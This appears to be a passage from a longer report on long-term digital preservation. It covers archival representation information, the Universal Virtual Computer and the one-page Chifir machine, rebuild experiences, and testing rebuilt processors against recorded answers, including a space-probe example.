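Suppose an archive holds the record from the beginning of the report, 0111100 0100101. A reader needs to know that these are two words in Hamming's code, that they stand for 12 and 5, that the 12 belongs to option A, and that higher is better. Without the last fact, the reader might read the numbers as ranks, with 1 the best, and choose B. If the archive stores this explanation as a text file, the reader also needs a table showing which number stands for which letter, and even if that table is on paper, the reader still needs to know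 English.

Kilbride (2018), of the Digital Preservation Coalition, points out that people need representation information to interpret representation information, which seems to require a map of all knowledge. OAIS avoids this by having each archive choose a designated community, the readers it serves, and take their existing knowledge for granted, so the explanations can stop there. For a photograph, RODA Community's *Representation Information* suggests that the words "JPEG image" could be enough for today's readers. Readers who had never heard of JPEG would need a description of the format.

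The chain therefore ends with a person outside the archive. In the terms used for machines, this reader is part of the trusted base, and no check on the stored files tests what the reader knows. Choosing a broader community doesn't remove this dependence on the reader's knowledge. Underdown and Talboom, of the UK's National Archives, cite a study's conclusion that the community "cannot be everybody", because that would require an unfeasible amount of representation information.

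Readers' knowledge also changes. OAIS includes this among the things an archive must deal with, and the 2025 edition adds a function for monitoring such changes. It also introduces "preservation objectives", so that archives can test more consistently whether their readers can understand the material unaided. For example, an archive could test both the stored bits and the reader's ability to interpret them by giving the record and its explanation to someone who has never seen them and asking which option to choose.

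### A computer that exists only as a description

A written description of a complicated format is long, and a future programmer has to turn it into working software. Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed to archive the decoding software itself. Software needs a computer to run on, so he designed an imaginary one, the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC), simple enough for people to rebuild long after today's machines are gone. Lorie and van Diessen (2005), in *UVC*, give the full specification. The method has three steps:

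1. An archivist writes a program for the UVC that decodes a file format, and stores it with the files.
2. A future programmer reads the specification and writes an emulator, a program that makes whatever computer is then in use behave like the UVC.
3. The emulator runs the old decoder, which outputs the contents of the file as labelled items.

The UVC has 25 instructions. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, can be any length, so no result is too big to fit. It has no bytes, and it represents a negative number as a positive number with a separate sign. Speed was secondary, so Lorie and van Diessen could choose what was easiest to explain. By 2005 the National Library of the Netherlands was using a working version.

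The decoder is now stored as data, so error-correcting codes and hashes protect it, much as they would protect a stored mind in the lock-in proposal. The emulator still has to be correct, and Lorie and van Diessen describe a program for testing it that covers every instruction, as well as loading, memory and communication.

Their specification also includes a small example program with known answers. It multiplies the whole numbers up to a given limit, then multiplies the result by 10. For a limit of 4, the intermediate results are 2, 6 and 24, and the final answer is 240. The program calls itself with 3, then 2, then 1, and each call needs its own copy of its number. If an emulator let each call overwrite the previous call's number, the results would be 1, 1, 1 and 10, and the programmer would know something was wrong. But the example uses only 15 of the 25 instructions, and addition is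 not among them, so an emulator that added wrongly could still pass.

Examples can also settle what a description leaves unclear. For the instruction that loads a constant, the main text of the UVC specification puts the constant's length in the instruction itself, while the summary table puts it in a register. Someone with only the table could build the wrong machine. The example program writes the length directly, as an 8 for an eight-bit constant, which fits only the main text.

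Even a perfect emulator will reproduce a faulty decoder's errors. Lorie and van Diessen therefore recommend running each decoder on every file in the archive and comparing the results with the original software's while that software still works. For interactive programs, where nobody can try every possible session, they accept testing a reasonably large sample.

### Fifteen instructions on one page

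*The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015* (Nguyen and Kay, 2015) describes Chifir, a machine designed to be simple enough for a future archaeologist to rebuild in an afternoon. Nguyen and Kay judged the UVC too complicated for this because its specification takes dozens of pages. Chifir's specification fits on one page. They designed it to emulate the Xerox Alto, a 1970s computer, and left out anything the Alto lacked, such as fractions and signed numbers. Emulating a very different computer would require a different simple machine.

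They imagined a disk engraved with 0s and 1s that a person could read through a microscope. A short English text on the front explains how to turn the first stretch of bits into a picture of the one-page description. The remaining bits are a program for the machine that page describes.

Chifir's memory has about two million numbered cells of 32 bits each. Each instruction consists of four numbers: one that identifies the operation, and the addresses of three cells, A, B and C.

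| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Jump to the address held in A |
| 2 | Jump to the address held in A if B holds 0 |
| 3 | Put the current instruction's address in A |
| 4–6 | Copy a number between cells, directly or through a cell that holds an address |
| 7–11 | Add, subtract, multiply, divide, or find the remainder |
| 12 | Put 1 in A if B is less than C, otherwise 0 |
| 13 | Combine B and C bit by bit with NAND and put the result in A |
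| 14 | Redraw the screen |
| 15 | Put the next key typed in A |

Suppose cell 100 holds option A's score of 12 and cell 101 holds option B's score of 5. The instruction 12, 102, 101, 100 puts a 1 in cell 102, because 5 is less than 12, and the program stays with A. If the archaeologist misreads "less" as "greater", cell 102 gets a 0 and the program switches to B.

### What happened when people rebuilt it

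In *Bootstrapping instruction set*, Sitaker (2018) reports writing the processor in 32 minutes and about 70 lines of C, then adding a screen in another 28 minutes. By that measure, Nguyen and Kay easily met their goal.

Checking that the rebuilt machine was right was harder, because the description came with no test cases. When Sitaker wrote a one-instruction program to test the new screen, the program had a bug and also exposed one in the emulator. The processor code, *chifir.c*, has another small fault. It rejects any address greater than the number of cells, but the cells are numbered from 0, so it accepts one address just past the end of memory, which has no effect until a program uses that address.

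The description also doesn't specify what happens if a program divides by zero, uses an address outside memory or contains one of the more than four billion instruction numbers that have no meaning. Sitaker argues that such gaps are worse in an archive than in an ordinary computer, because the archaeologist presumably has no working machine to compare with.

In June 2026 a programmer rebuilt the machine from the picture on a simulated disk. A hobbyist had made the disk to hold Cuneiforth, a small programming system for Chifir. link2xt (2026), in *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0*, reports that the system ran, after some repairs to the description:

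- The page says that the machine moves on by four cells after every instruction except 1 and 2. Taken literally, a machine that reached instruction 2 when B did not hold 0 would neither jump nor move on, so it would repeat the instruction forever.
- The computer file stores the disk's bits in groups of eight, and nothing says which end of a group comes first. A programmer can find out by trying.
- The Enter and Backspace keys worked only after link2xt changed the numbers they sent.
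- The page does not explain what happens when a result doesn't fit in 32 bits.

The last gap could go unnoticed for a long time. In link2xt's version, numbers wrap around like a car's odometer, so 5 − 12 gives 4,294,967,289, and adding 12 brings back 5. Another programmer might make subtraction stop at 0, in which case 5 − 12 + 12 would give 12. Both machines would give the same result for every calculation that stays within range. Sitaker, working from the original paper, had thought the rule for overflow was clear.

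Nobody seems to have run the Smalltalk-72 system that Nguyen and Kay used as their example. Sitaker could not find a released copy, and a participant in the forum discussion *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing* searched but found no sign of anyone running it on Chifir. Another participant noted that Smalltalk-72 is hardly usable without a mouse, and Chifir has only a keyboard. The rebuilds therefore show that people can recover a small machine from a page of text, but not yet that they can recover the software it was meant to preserve.

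### Why a small, frozen machine helps

If a machine takes an hour to rebuild, many people can rebuild it separately. Each may misread the description, but they are unlikely to all make the same mistakes, so running the same program on several rebuilds will expose many of the errors. Sitaker notes that independent rebuilds would also defeat alterations of the kind Thompson hid in a compiler. They don't help much where the description is wrong or where most readers would fill a gap in it the same way.

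Rebuilding the machine can also correct its description, provided the description's writers are still available. McCullough (1982), in *Implementing the Smalltalk-80 System*, recounts that a team at the electronics company Tektronix built the system from its formal specification and found errors in both the specification and its own work. The specification's writers then corrected it. An archive should therefore have outsiders rebuild its machine before sealing the description. In *Long-term storage of digital information*, the Norwegian Computing Center (NR) takes the further precaution of storing several different descriptions of one simple machine on film, in a form that people can read directly.

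If the instruction set is frozen, a recorded test that the archivists ran on the first version still has the same correct answer a thousand years later. Smaller numbers also make it practical to test every case. At a billion additions a second, testing every pair of Chifir's 32-bit numbers would take 585 years, but testing every pair of 16-bit numbers would take about four seconds. Sitaker recommends testing every case for any operation with at most 32 bits of total input.

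The main drawback is slow execution. On Chifir, a Smalltalk program would run on a Smalltalk system, which runs on an emulated Alto, which runs on an emulated Chifir, which runs on the archaeologist's computer. If each of the three layers between the program and the computer needs 20 steps to carry out one step of the layer above, the program runs 8,000 times slower than it would directly on the computer. Nguyen and Kay described their Smalltalk-76 development environment for Chifir as "very slow". Chifir's instructions are also bulky, at 128 bits each, which matters if someone has to engrave them.

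Chifir's simplicity also moves complexity into the software that runs on it. Chifir has no instructions for the Alto's peculiarities, so the Alto emulator has to reproduce them, and a mistake in the emulator remains even when Chifir is rebuilt correctly. Chifir's fifteen instructions are easy to check, but the emulator and the Smalltalk system it runs are much larger.

### When the machine has to read its own description

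A space probe could use the same approach when it has to change its processor design to suit local materials. If all its software runs on a Chifir-like machine, only the emulator has to change. Everything else stays identical bit for bit, so the old hashes still apply. The emulator can be short, and Sitaker suggests an upper limit of 512 lines.

But human readers did more for Chifir than follow instructions. link2xt saw that the rule for instruction 2 could not be meant literally. Someone trying out bit orders can recognize a page of text. A probe has to read the description with its current interpreter. If that interpreter is faulty, the probe may build the wrong machine and then misjudge the tests.

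Suppose the probe's old comparison circuit has the defect described at the beginning of the report, so it treats the top bit of a four-bit number as 0. The probe builds a sound new processor and tests it by having it compute whether 5 is less than 12. The new processor outputs 1, for true. The old circuit reads 12 as 4, so the probe's own calculation gives 0. If the probe relies on that calculation, it will reject the sound processor and may keep changing the design until the defect reappears.

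Answers recorded at home would prevent this. The test file contains the inputs 5 and 12 and the answer 1, and the probe only has to check whether the new processor outputs the same bit, which doesn't require a definition of "less". The test therefore removes the need for most of the reader's knowledge. It only requires delivering inputs and comparing strings of bits, which a small separate circuit can do.

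The answers can show that a new processor is wrong, but not how to build a correct one. A probe with a badly damaged interpreter might never produce a processor that passes, and its lineage would end. The comparing circuit must also be able to block a failed processor from going into service, because if it only reports its result to the old processor, the faulty interpreter still controls whether the new one is used.
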